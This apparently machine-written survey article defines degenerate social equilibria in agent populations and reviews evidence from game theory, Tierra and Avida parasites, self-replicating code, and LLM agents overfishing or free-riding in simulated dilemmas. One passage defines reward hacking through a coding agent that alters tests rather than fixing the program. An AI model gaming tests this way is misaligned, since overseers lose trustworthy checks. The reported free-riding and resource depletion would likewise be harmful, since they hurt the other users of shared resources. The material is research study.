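# Degenerate social equilibria in open-ended agent societies

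## What counts as a degenerate social equilibrium

A degenerate social equilibrium is a lasting, unintended and harmful pattern of behaviour in a population of interacting artificial agents. It either leaves the whole population far below what it could achieve or lets some agents gain by making others lose. A small example is a group of pricing programs that all keep prices high though no one told them to. The idea draws on game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose; on artificial life, which builds populations of programs that copy themselves and compete; and on newer work with agents driven by large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots.

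### Agents and societies

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the actions, usually with a memory and some tools. *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate* (Chen, Badshah and colleagues, 2025) describes such agents as having memory, perception and the ability to reflect. One example is a shopping assistant that compares offers, records late deliveries and places the order. An agent society is a population of artificial agents that interact repeatedly and affect one another's success, such as a thousand of these assistants buying from a few hundred automated sellers. The members need not contain a language model, so simple pricing algorithms or short pieces of self-copying code can also form a society.

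Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter definition in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*. They reserve "society" for large populations with sustained interaction, in which each agent has its own objective, decides for itself and lives under shared rules. A planner, a coder and a reviewer working on one program don't qualify because they serve a single goal. Two or three agents negotiating a price are too few, and a chatbot's billions of separate conversations don't affect one another. Lee and colleagues also exclude trading algorithms that execute a fixed strategy, and they hold that no existing system fully qualifies. Their standard is therefore a poor way to select evidence, since it would exclude every experiment so far. But they give a sound reason for studying populations, which is that agents that each do competent work for their own users can still form an inefficient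 or unstable whole.

### Dilemmas, equilibria and attractors

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by defecting but all lose if all defect. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of many AI assistants sharing an online service with a limit on requests. Each assistant serves its user best by sending requests aggressively, but if too many do so, the service slows down for everyone.

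The Prisoner's Dilemma is the two-player version. Suppose two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). Mutual defection is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own. Both players would do better under mutual cooperation, a fact that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) calls disturbing.

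A Nash equilibrium need not last in a population, however. In a game where two agents earn 2 each if both play A and 1 each otherwise, universal B is a Nash equilibrium because nobody gains by switching alone. But a lone A player also earns 1, so selection does not remove it. When a second A player appears, the two earn 2 whenever they meet, and A spreads.

The biologist John Maynard Smith proposed a stronger condition to deal with this. Write π(x | y) for the payoff of strategy x against strategy y. A strategy σ is an evolutionarily stable strategy if, for every other strategy μ, one of these holds:

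- π(σ | σ) > π(μ | σ), so that a newcomer does worse against the residents than they do against one another; or
- π(σ | σ) = π(μ | σ) and π(σ | μ) > π(μ | μ), so that the newcomer ties against residents, but residents do better against newcomers than newcomers do among themselves.

This is equivalent to saying that, below some threshold share of the population, any invading strategy earns less than the resident one.

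Stability of this kind does not make an outcome good. In the Hawk-Dove game, two animals contest a resource worth V. Hawks fight until they are injured, at a cost C, or the opponent backs down. Doves retreat from Hawks and share with other Doves. When C is larger than V, the evolutionarily stable strategy is to play Hawk with probability V/C. With V = 2 and C = 4, animals play Hawk half the time and earn 0.5 on average. In a population of Doves, each would earn 1, but the population would not be stable because a single Hawk among them would earn 2.

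An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that a population moves towards and returns to after a small disturbance. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), which models competition among types of LLM agent, describes attractors as stable points where the frequencies of strategies stop changing. Movement towards an attractor often comes from payoff-biased imitation, in which agents tend to copy the strategies of those who earn more. If one defector joins 999 cooperators who play the Prisoner's Dilemma with random partners and imitate in this way, the population moves towards universal defection. A population made up only of cooperators also stays as it is, because imitators cannot copy a strategy that nobody uses, but it is not an attractor, since one defector is enough to upset it.

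*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) states that, without intervention, populations converge towards equilibria in which all defect. This holds for random mixing and simple imitation, but not everywhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes simulations by Nowak and May in which agents on a grid play only with their neighbours. With a payoff of 2.8 for defecting against a cooperator and 1.1 for mutual cooperation, defection took over within a few generations. When the payoff for defecting was only 1.2, cooperators and defectors coexisted in a stable cycle. When it was 1.61, with 1.01 for mutual cooperation, the grid kept changing and no strategy was stable.

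### The public goods game

The public goods game extends the dilemma to groups. In the version that Willis and colleagues use, each of n agents holds one unit and either contributes it or keeps it. The game multiplies the contributions by a factor k and divides the result equally among all n, whether or not they paid. An agent's payoff is therefore

(number of contributors × k / n), plus 1 if the agent defects.

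With k = 2 the payoffs per round are as follows.

| Payoff to | Group of 4 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| each agent, if all contribute | 2 | 2 |
| each agent, if all defect | 1 | 1 |
| a lone defector | 2.5 | 2.97 |
| each contributor beside a lone defector | 1.5 | 1.97 |
| a lone contributor | 0.5 | 0.03 |

An agent that contributes one unit gets back only k/n, which is 0.5 in a group of 4 and 0.03 in a group of 64. As long as k is less than n, the agent earns more by keeping the unit, whatever the others do, but the group as a whole gains from the contribution as long as k is greater than 1. Moving from 4 agents to 64 raises the gain from defecting from 0.5 to 0.97. It also reduces the loss that one defector causes each of the others from 0.5 to 0.03, which hardly anyone would notice.

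Such outcomes can be compared by their welfare efficiency, which is the total payoff rescaled so that 0 is the worst the game allows and 1 the best. In this game it equals the share of agents who contribute. The total payoff is n plus (k − 1) for every contributor, so subtracting the minimum, n, and dividing by the range, n(k − 1), gives the number of contributors divided by n. One defector in a group of 4 thus leaves an efficiency of 0.75. Universal defection scores 0, and the simulated populations of Willis and colleagues came close to this in groups of 64.

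### Three tests

An equilibrium of an agent society is a pattern of behaviour that the society's own dynamics keep in place, whether those dynamics are imitation, learning, reproduction or simply the agents' replies to one another. This is wider than a Nash equilibrium, and it includes cycles and populations that fluctuate around an attractor. Such an equilibrium is degenerate if it meets all of these conditions:

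1. It persists under the society's own dynamics.
2. It is far less efficient than a feasible alternative, or some agents gain by making others lose.
3. Nobody designed it.

A social pattern, good or bad, is an equilibrium only if it persists when a few agents try something else. Universal cooperation among imitators, for example, lasts only until a defector appears. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), a study of social norms among LLM agents, therefore adds an adversarial disruption to test whether a norm is "stable or merely settled".

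The efficiency condition compares an outcome with what the same agents could achieve with the same resources, which does not always require everyone to cooperate. In the Collective Risk Dilemma, another game from Willis and colleagues, every agent receives 2 if at least half the group pays to prevent a disaster, and each agent that does not pay keeps 1. Total payoff is highest when exactly half pay, which gives the payers 2 and the others 3. This arrangement is not degenerate, because another payment would raise nobody's payoff and the agents that abstain therefore do not reduce the payers' payoffs. It is also a Nash equilibrium, since a payer who withdraws triggers the disaster and drops from 2 to 1. Universal defection is a Nash equilibrium too, but it is degenerate because everybody gets 1 when a self-sustaining alternative would give everybody at least 2. In a group of 64, its efficiency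 is about 0.24 rather than 0, because the total payoff is lowest when the payers fall one short of the threshold and lose their contributions.

The definition also covers gains made at others' expense, because a test of efficiency alone would miss pure transfers. If one agent takes 4 and another gets 0 when each could have had 2, the total is unchanged. How large a shortfall counts as "far" less efficient is a matter of judgement, with no natural cut-off.

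An equilibrium counts as unintended if nobody designed the outcome, even if someone designed part of the agents' behaviour. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) places agents with a fixed extreme stance in a population. It treats that stance as specified behaviour and separately examines the pattern that may arise between those agents and the rest, who change their responses more than the extremists do. Only that pattern can count as unintended. Willis and colleagues present a harder case, because they asked language models for openly selfish strategies. But they also asked for public-spirited ones and let imitation determine the mix, so they did not choose the outcome. By contrast, high prices in a marketplace are intended if the operator wrote the rules to keep them high.

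Game theorists use "degenerate" in an unrelated technical sense. *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games* (von Stengel, 2021) defines a two-player game as nondegenerate if no mixed strategy that spreads its probability over s pure strategies has more than s pure best responses. A game is therefore degenerate if, for instance, one pure strategy has two pure best responses. A game can be degenerate in this sense without having a degenerate social equilibrium, and vice versa. The Prisoner's Dilemma is nondegenerate because defection is the only best response to every strategy, but its equilibrium is still bad. The game of A and B described earlier is degenerate because A and B are equally good responses to B, but a population drifts out of its bad equilibrium.

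### How an open-ended society can settle

A system is open-ended if it has no fixed final goal and can keep producing new behaviour. Some definitions, read literally, seem to rule out any equilibrium in an open-ended society, including a degenerate one. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of LLM agents in a simulated world, requires novelty to accumulate "without convergence to a fixed equilibrium". López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, look for continual novelty that does not settle into fixed or cyclic states, though they grant that the field has no full consensus on a definition.

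An open-ended society can settle in one dimension of behaviour while it keeps changing in others, so there is no contradiction. Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019), in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, report that researchers now recognise several kinds of open-endedness, more than one of which can occur in a single system. For example, new kinds of entity may keep appearing, or the capacity to evolve may itself evolve. A system doesn't have to produce every kind of novelty at once. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) defines a system as open-ended, from an observer's point of view, if its products are both novel and learnable. They are novel if an observer who stops learning at some date finds later products harder and harder to predict, and learnable if a longer history improves the predictions. (Flipping through television channels is novel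 but not learnable, because past channels don't help the viewer predict the next.) A market of agents could meet this definition by inventing new products, sales pitches and quite possibly ways to cheat for years, while the share of sellers who cheat stayed at 60 percent.

Time matters as well, because a system can keep changing and yet spend most of its time in one settled regime or another. Tangled Nature, a simple computer model of an ecosystem, is an example. Each type of organism is a string of binary digits, and a fixed random table determines how each type helps or harms the others. Individuals reproduce more readily when the types around them are helpful and the world is uncrowded. They die at random, and their offspring sometimes mutate. Marchetti and Jensen (2025), in *Directionality measures in evolutionary ecological networks*, ran the model with strings of 20 digits, which allows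 about a million types. For long periods, a small core of mutually supportive types held most of the population, surrounded by short-lived mutants. Then a mutant would set off a brief, chaotic reshuffle, and a different core would take over. *Tangled Nature*, the paper that first described the model, reports that the stable periods slowly lengthen on average and concludes that the switching probably never ends.

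An equilibrium in an open-ended society is a regime in which a pattern, along some stated dimension, lasts much longer than the agents take to revise their strategies or replace one another. A long-lasting regime is not necessarily degenerate. For example, helpful relations became predominant as the system evolved in Marchetti and Jensen's simulations. A finite run also cannot prove that a regime is permanent. López-Díaz and colleagues simulated networks of 100 on-off switches for a million steps, and point out that a network with 2^100 possible states may contain cycles too long or too slow to show up in that time. A claim that a regime persists should therefore state the length of the run.

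Many agent societies are only partly open-ended. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) places many current systems, such as language models with added memory, on a continuum between static and fully open-ended. Older systems often stalled. According to *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, the artificial-life programs Tierra and Avida produced a rich variety of digital organisms at first, but this gradually tapered off.

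### What falls outside the definition

A passing crisis is not a degenerate social equilibrium because it does not persist. If trading agents all sell at once and prices recover the next day, the crash may have been costly, but nothing sustained it. The chaotic reshuffles in the Tangled Nature model are also passing crises.

Removing the culprit ends a single agent's misconduct but not a degenerate social equilibrium. For example, banning the only dishonest seller in a market ends the dishonesty, but where cheating is an equilibrium, another seller starts cheating in the banned seller's place because it is profitable.

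Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns a high score in a way the score's designer did not want, as when a coding agent alters the tests instead of fixing the program. It requires only one agent and arises because the score fails to capture the goal. In the public goods game, universal defection follows even if the payoffs measure exactly what each user wants. Reward hacking can also become a degenerate social equilibrium if a successful hack spreads through a population by imitation and persists.

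A society can be stuck in universal defection even when every agent's program runs as written, so debugging the programs one at a time would find no fault. This differs from a software fault, which a programmer can locate and repair. Chen and colleagues observe that developers often regard invented facts and drifting memory in LLM agents as faults of this kind, but would themselves prefer to study such failures for the hidden assumptions they expose.

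The degenerate equilibria that researchers have looked for in agent societies are of six main kinds:

- parasitism, in which agents reproduce or profit by using others' resources at the others' cost;
- free-riding, in which agents take the benefit of a shared good without paying towards it;
- harmful norms, which agents keep up although they are unfair or pointless;
- collusion, in which sellers keep prices above the competitive level;
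- deceptive markets, in which misleading buyers pays better than serving them;
- coercion or collapse, in which force or disorder takes over a simulated town.

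## Parasitism among self-replicating programs

A program that copies itself needs memory to hold the copy and processor time to make it. A parasitic program gets part of what it needs from another program and harms that program by doing so. The best-known case arose in Tierra, a simulated computer that the biologist Thomas Ray built to study evolution. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) started Tierra with one hand-written program that could only reproduce, and everything else, including the parasites, evolved from it.

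### How Tierra works

Tierra's programs share a memory that holds 60,000 instructions. Each program has its own simulated processor, and the processors take turns running. Ray could make every turn the same length or vary the length with the program's size.

The first program, which Ray called the ancestor, is 80 instructions long and reproduces as follows:

1. It locates its own beginning and end and subtracts one address from the other to get its length.
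2. It reserves a block of memory of that length for its offspring.
3. It calls its copying routine, a part of its own code that transfers the program one instruction at a time.
4. It divides. The offspring receives its own processor, and the parent goes back to step 2.

Programs in Tierra find places in the code by label instead of by numeric address. A label is a sequence of two kinds of do-nothing instructions, written 0 and 1. The ancestor has the label 1111 at its beginning, 1110 at its end and 1100 at its copying routine. To call the routine, a program gives the complementary pattern, 0011, and Tierra searches in both directions for the nearest 1100. A program can write only to its own block of memory and its offspring's, but it can read and run any other program's code.

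Variation comes from random errors. Tierra flips about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copy, and one somewhere in memory for every 10,000 instructions they execute. Instructions also occasionally produce the wrong result, for example by adding two instead of one.

When memory is about 80 percent full, a part of the system called the reaper starts removing programs from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom. A program moves up when it executes an instruction that causes an error, and down when it succeeds at certain difficult instructions. The reaper therefore removes mainly old and faulty programs.

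### How one flipped bit made a parasite

Instruction 42 of the ancestor is the third digit in the label of the copying routine. If a mutation flips it, the label changes from 1100 to 1110, which marks the end of the program. The mutant therefore calculates its length as 45 and copies only its first 45 instructions. Its offspring has no copying routine and cannot reproduce alone.

But the offspring still contains the call to 0011. If an intact program lies within the search limit, usually 200 to 400 instructions, Tierra finds the matching label there. The parasite's processor then runs the host's routine, which copies the parasite. Ray reports that parasites typically appeared within the first few million executed instructions. This is an observation, not a measured rate. Collections of such stories also favour striking ones. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) chose the stories in *The Surprising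 Creativity of Digital Evolution* from 90 submissions.

The parasite reproduces faster than its host because it has less to copy. The ancestor executes 813 instructions for each offspring after the first, or about ten for every instruction copied. If copying time is proportional to length and all turns are equally long, the 45-instruction parasite needs 56 percent of the time its 80-instruction host does, and produces about 1.8 offspring for each of the host's. The true ratio is probably a little lower, because some steps, such as reserving memory, take as long for a short program as for a long one.

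The advantage also depends on how Ray set the length of each program's turn on the processor. If turns are proportional to program length, the parasite gets 56 percent of the host's processor time and has 56 percent of the work to do, so the two reproduce equally fast. Reproduction speed also depends on how efficiently a program copies itself. According to the University of Delaware's Messenger, the smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. Its shorter length alone would make it 3.6 times as fast, so evolution must also have made the copying more efficient.

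The parasite runs the host's code on its own processor time, so it harms the host only indirectly, when its offspring fill memory that the host's offspring could have used. As hosts become scarce, more parasites lie too far from a copying routine to use it. Their calls fail, the errors push them up the reaper's queue, and they die. The hosts then recover. With mutation switched off, the ancestor and parasite populations kept cycling this way indefinitely.

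### Resistance, hyper-parasites and cheaters

With mutation on, the hosts also changed, and some programs of 79 instructions resisted the 45-instruction parasite. When Ray placed one parasite between two of these programs, it reproduced a little and then died out. Programs of this size dominated populations for long periods, during which parasites repeatedly appeared but failed to spread.

A parasite of 51 instructions occasionally overcame host resistance. In the case Ray tested, seven instructions of unknown origin had replaced one instruction of the old parasite. The new parasite coexisted with a resistant host in a stable cycle. Ray tested 14 other genotypes of the same length, and none could invade.

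Another line of hosts, which Ray called hyper-parasites, exploited the parasites in turn. One differed from the ancestor by 19 instructions but kept its length of 80 instructions. Its copying routine does not return control to the program that called it, so when a parasite calls the routine, the parasite's processor continues into the hyper-parasite's reproductive loop. There the processor picks up the hyper-parasite's address and length, and from then on it copies the hyper-parasite.

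Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction, which left a population of close relatives. Programs of 61 instructions then evolved, 24 percent shorter than the ancestor. They could reproduce only next to similar programs, because each relied on a neighbour to pass control back to its beginning. Cheaters of 27 instructions later appeared between these cooperating neighbours and captured the processor as control passed between them.

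Nobody designed these parasitic relationships, in which programs gained at other programs' expense, most plainly when one captured another's processor. The cycle of ancestor and parasite is an equilibrium as long as nothing new evolves, but a resistant host can end it. Exploitation itself lasted longer in Tierra, recurring in one form after another.

### Replicators that arise from random code

Ray wrote the first replicator himself, but newer experiments start without one. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues filled a memory with 131,072 random programs of 64 bytes each, in a language with ten instructions. In every round, their simulation joined the programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program and split the result back into two. The simulation did not reward copying, but self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds in 40 percent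 of 1,000 runs.

A replicator in this system takes its partner's memory by writing its own code over it. This destroys the partner, so the relation is closer to predation than to parasitism. A parasite like Tierra's would lack a copying routine and depend on its partner's. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe competition and coexistence among replicators, but they mention parasites only when they discuss Tierra. The closest thing to parasitism in their own results is a period of "zero-poisoning" in one run. The first replicator in that run could not tolerate zeros in the code, and a different family of replicators took over only after this period. If the replicators' own code had copied the zeros, the zeros would have been very simple parasites, but the paper does not describe them that way.

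A replicator may also arise and then vanish. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues placed one working replicator in a random population, it took over within 128 rounds in only 22 percent of runs. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) separated a replicator's appearance from its spread, using a test that detects single replicators. On average, the paired system went through 5 million programs before the first replicator appeared, while random sampling from a well-chosen mix of bytes needed only 94,000. Interaction is therefore not an especially good way to find replicators, contrary to what the 2024 paper had suggested, but they need it to spread. The same distinction matters for parasites, since a parasite produced by mutation will not necessarily multiply.

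Replicators can reduce the number of tasks a population solves even without parasites. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) gave random 32-byte programs the task of evaluating polynomials. A program that succeeded was more likely to interact with others, but it still had to evolve its own means of copying. The first successful replicators used all 32 bytes for copying, and the number of solved tasks fell as they displaced programs that solved them. Later replicators used a block-copy instruction that needs only a few bytes, and the number recovered.

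The population left this slump on its own. Cicala and colleagues also ran a test without the block-copy instruction and its close relatives. Compact copiers still took over reliably as long as solving tasks brought more interactions. Without that incentive, the takeover was still incomplete after ten million rounds, so a bulky way of copying can last a very long time if nothing favours the alternative strongly enough.

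### The argument that parasites are inevitable

Koonin, Wolf and Katsnelson (2017), in *Inevitability of the emergence and persistence of genetic parasites*, argue that any evolving system of simple replicators will produce parasites. They have molecules in mind, but the reasoning also fits programs. A replicator in their argument contains instructions for building a copying machine and a signal by which the machine recognises what to copy. The argument runs as follows:

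1. The building instructions and the recognition signal are at least partly separate. In Tierra, for example, a program can lose its copying routine and keep the labels that mark its beginning and end.
2. Copying is never perfect, so sooner or later some copy loses part of the building instructions but keeps the signal. Other replicators' machines can still copy it, and it is a parasite.
3. Shorter replicators copy faster and use fewer resources. The parasite therefore multiplies, and if everything mixes freely it may destroy its hosts and itself.
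4. A perfect defence would have to check the whole replicator, so that any missing part blocked copying. Such checking costs something and brings no benefit when parasites are absent. Hosts that check less then do better, and the population becomes vulnerable again.

The paper's equations show how strong a defence must be. Let R be the number of hosts, P the number of parasites and K the capacity of the environment. The parasite is q times shorter than the host and copies q times as fast. A defence of strength e divides the parasite's copying rate by 1 + e and the host's by 1 + αe, where α measures the cost. With decay rates d_R and d_P, the populations change as follows:

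dR/dt = R²/(1 + αe) × (1 − (R + P/q)/K) − d_R R

dP/dt = qRP/(1 + e) × (1 − (R + P/q)/K) − d_P P

Suppose that the hosts are at equilibrium and a few parasites arrive. Setting dR/dt to zero gives the value of R(1 − R/K), and putting this into the second equation shows that the parasites decline only if

(1 + e)/(1 + αe) > q × d_R/d_P.

If hosts and parasites decay equally fast, the right-hand side is q. For a parasite half as long as its host, q is 2. With α = 0.25, the defence must then be stronger than e = 2. A defence of e = 2 cuts the parasite's copying rate to a third and the host's to two thirds. With α at 0.5 or above, no defence is strong enough, because the left-hand side never exceeds 1/α. Once the parasites are gone, a mutant host without the defence copies 1.5 times as fast as the others and replaces them, and the next parasite can invade.

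Koonin and colleagues also argue from physics that defence must burden the host, since erasing information requires a minimum amount of energy. Eric van Nimwegen, whose review appears with the paper, accepted the evolutionary reasoning but called the physics mistaken. He objected that replicators spend energy by their nature and that nothing suggests evolution minimises it. He added that working versions of a signal might be so isolated that mutation cannot lead from one to another, and that some perfectly defended hosts might survive permanently beside weaker ones that sustain the parasites. Koonin and colleagues replied that they claim no mathematical proof, and they changed "thermodynamic" to "evolutionary" instability in the title. The objection to the physics does little to weaken the argument, because the fourth step requires only that defence burdens the host in some way. It often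 does, for instance when a defence attacks the host's own code. Even if some hosts were immune, the population would still contain parasites.

Parasites that arise may not persist. *Stable coevolutionary regimes for genetic parasites and their hosts* (Berezovskaya, Karev and colleagues, 2018), which shares three authors with the 2017 paper, analyses the same equations in full. In these equations, hosts and parasites can coexist only at one exact value of q. At any other value, either the parasites die out or the whole system collapses. A population without parasites can be stable if its defence is strong enough, burdens the hosts little enough and does not erode. Stable coexistence becomes possible with a more specialised parasite that gets all its resources from the host, so that the environment's capacity no longer limits it directly.

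Tierra's hosts recovered from parasites, whereas the hosts in these equations die out, probably because they reproduce differently. In the equations, one replicator has to meet another to be copied, which is why the growth term contains R². When hosts become rare, they meet too seldom for copying to make up for decay. A host in Tierra runs its own copying routine and can reproduce alone, so a few survivors are enough to restore the population. The risk of collapse is therefore greatest where hosts depend on one another for copying. Most AI agents do not copy themselves, so whether selection favours exploitation among them is a separate question.

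### How space and compartments protect hosts

Most models in which hosts survive parasites keep the hosts from mixing freely. According to the theory summarized in *Inevitability of Genetic Parasites* (Iranzo, Puigbo and colleagues, 2016), parasites necessarily evolve among primitive replicators, and compartments are the main way to contain them.

*Co-evolution of replicators and their parasites* (Spirov, 2023), a review of the field, describes a classic example called the hypercycle, in which replicator A helps to copy B, B helps C, and C helps A. A mutant that accepts help without giving any can break the circle and leave only one type of replicator alive. But if the replicators live in separate bubbles, a parasite ruins only its own bubble, while bubbles with an intact circle grow and divide. Selection among bubbles therefore favours cooperation, even though the parasite has the advantage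 within a bubble.

Limiting interactions to nearby programs can have a similar effect, because it slows anything that spreads by contact. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also ran their random programs on a grid of 240 by 135 cells, where each program could interact only with those within two cells. In a fully mixed population of n programs, a replicator typically takes over half of them in about log n steps, but on a square grid the time grows with the side length, √n. For the 32,400 programs on their grid, log₂ n is about 15 and √n is 180. Because replicators spread more slowly on the grid, several kinds can coexist.

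Experiments with Stringmol, a system of short programs that copy other programs but not themselves, allow a direct comparison of well-mixed and spatial populations. Spirov recounts that parasites quickly drove everything to extinction in the early, well-mixed versions. In 2021, Hickinbotham and colleagues placed the programs in a spatial environment. Shorter parasites still appeared almost at once, and many runs still ended in extinction. In the runs that lasted long enough, hosts and parasites formed moving waves across the space and kept evolving. The hosts became shorter and evolved ways to distinguish copies of themselves from parasites. They also slowed the copying process, which narrowed the parasites' advantage.

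Sometimes these defences made parasites rare. The hosts then lost the defences and became simpler, and parasites returned, much as in the fourth step of the inevitability argument. The new parasites came from mutated hosts, not from surviving parasites, so deleting every parasite would have stopped parasitism only temporarily. Spatial structure let the hosts survive parasitism but did not end it.

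### When parasites make their hosts more complex

Parasites may also drive hosts to evolve abilities they would otherwise lack. The main evidence comes from Avida, a successor to Tierra that allows controlled experiments. Hosts in Avida obtain resources by computing any of nine logical functions. Their only built-in logical instruction is NAND, which gives 0 only when both inputs are 1, and they must build every other function from it. The hardest function, EQU, tests whether two inputs are equal and needs at least five NAND operations.

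Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014), in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, started populations with hosts that could compute only NOT, which takes one NAND. A parasite could infect a host if both computed at least one function in common, and it then took 80 percent of the host's processor cycles. The harder functions earned hosts no extra resources. The authors measured complexity by the number of NAND operations in the hardest function that a host computed, with these results:

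| Treatment | Complexity of hosts |
|---|---|
| No parasites | Low; EQU evolved in 0 of 50 populations |
| Parasites evolving with hosts | Highest; EQU evolved in 17 of 50 |
| Parasites removed halfway | Between the two |
| Mix of parasites frozen as it stood halfway | Between the two |
| Changing mix of parasites replayed from earlier runs | Between the two |
| Only one resistant host, then one infective parasite, kept at each step | About the same as without parasites |

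Complexity rose because many parasites came to compute four or five functions and so could still infect types of host that had become rare. A host that returned to an old function could still be infected, so to escape it had to evolve a new one, which was usually harder. A simple arms race does not explain the rise, because a harder function gives no general protection. Switching functions let a host escape for a while, and the first new function was usually as simple as NOT, so without this collective memory of earlier hosts, the two sides could have cycled between two easy functions forever. Keeping only one parasite at a time removed the memory, and the extra complexity disappeared.

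Parasites may also support variety. Ray ran a Tierra community of hosts of 20 sizes with mutation turned off, and only the eight smallest sizes remained after 30 million instructions. When he added the 45-instruction parasite, 16 sizes remained, including the parasite. This single comparison is much weaker evidence than Zaman and colleagues' 50 populations per treatment.

Avida's parasites gain at their hosts' expense, and they persisted to the end in 38 of the 50 runs. But they don't meet the remaining condition for a degenerate equilibrium, that the relation evolve unaided, because people designed the parasitism. *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities* explains that free-living programs in Avida cannot evolve into parasites, nor parasites into free-living programs. If the relation had evolved that way, it would count as degenerate despite the complex hosts,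 because the definition concerns what the agents gain and lose. The hosts gained nothing from EQU except an escape from infection, though an observer who wants programs that compute EQU may still welcome the result.

Parasitism can therefore be degenerate and a source of innovation at the same time. It seems to produce innovation when the hosts survive, have an untried way to escape, and face parasites varied enough to block a return to their old ways. In the well-mixed Stringmol populations, parasites drove the hosts to extinction, so no innovation followed.

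Complex functions can also evolve without parasites. In an earlier Avida study that Zaman and colleagues cite, 23 of 50 parasite-free populations evolved the logic function EQU because simpler functions earned extra processor time according to their difficulty. This method avoids the losses that parasites cause their hosts, but the experimenters had to know in advance which simpler functions to reward.

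## Free-riding and the ruin of shared resources

Unlike a parasite in Tierra, which exploited a particular host, a free-rider exploits a common pool, so the loss falls on everyone who depends on the pool, usually including the free-rider. Tierra's hosts could evolve resistance, but a group member has no such defence against a free-rider it cannot exclude. Often it can only stop contributing too, which harms the pool further.

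Free-riders keep their money when members have to pay for a good, as in the public goods game. They can also exploit a good that already exists and renews itself, such as a fishery, by taking more than their share of what it can regrow. Overfishing can shrink a stock so far that it never recovers.

Researchers studied such dilemmas in learning programs before they studied them in language models. Starting in 2017, they trained reinforcement learners, which improve by trial and error, in sequential social dilemmas, games where cooperation is a pattern of behavior over many moves instead of a single choice.

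### Overfishing by mistake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) gave language models a shared resource in a simulation called GovSim. Five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, so each agent can take 10 tons a month forever. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fish never recover. Two other scenarios, a pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

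The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource alive for the full 12 months in 8 of 15 runs (53.3 percent). Claude 3 Opus did so in 46.7 percent of runs, and most models never did. Llama-3-70B's agents gained 20 units each over a whole run, which means they emptied the pool in the first month. Each could have gained 120 with restraint.

Much of this failure seems to come from miscalculation, since even a selfish agent gains from a lake that lasts. When Piatti and colleagues asked each model to choose a catch on its own, none chose a sustainable one more than 30 percent of the time. Scores on this test accounted for 92 percent of the variation in survival time between models. Survival also rose by four months on average when each agent's memory included a note that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. The note may have worked partly as a moral appeal, but it also gave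 agents the result of a calculation they would otherwise have had to do themselves. The collapse is permanent in either case, but agents that empty the lake by mistake are a different problem from agents that have good reason to empty it.

Piatti and colleagues also ran something close to an invasion test. They let four GPT-4o agents fish together for three months, then added a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53.3 to 33.3 percent, and the average gain fell from 66 units to 35. In at least one run, the established agents persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

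*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) reran GovSim with the same five-agent groups and, according to Willis and colleagues, extended it to other languages. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), Gupta, Zhong and colleagues built a harder fishery and tried some newer models. Their agents are not told how catches turn into payoffs and must learn it from experience. They must also eat a fixed amount each round. A run ends when the stock collapses, an agent starves or 50 rounds have passed.

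In a lake where fish grew back slowly, the smaller models collapsed early whatever attitude they started with. In a lake where fish grew back quickly, DeepSeek-R1 often reached the 50-round limit, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o typically lasted about 30 rounds. Some groups that began with altruistic maxims fished too little and starved even though the stock was healthy. Restraint therefore does not guarantee a good outcome when agents misjudge how much use the resource can sustain.

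### When better reasoning leads to free-riding

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that better reasoning can make free-riding worse, so miscalculation is not the only cause. The study compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each received 20 tokens per round, and the game multiplied contributions by 1.6 before sharing them out. Players also chose each round whether to join a group whose members could reward and punish one another or one without sanctions. Each player would have earned 52 tokens per round if everyone cooperated fully, and 40 if nobody contributed.

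Piedrahita and colleagues counted a contribution of 5 tokens or less as free-riding:

| Model | Free-riding | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 18.7 | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0% | 14.3 | 98.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 13.7 | 97.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 14.9 | 58.9% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 69% | 5.4 | 28.0% |
| o1-preview (reasoning, one run) | 51% | 9.2 | 47.6% |
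| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 7% | 9.3 | 42.9% |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 0% | 11.1 | 100% |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning, one run) | 30% | 12.6 | 70.5% |

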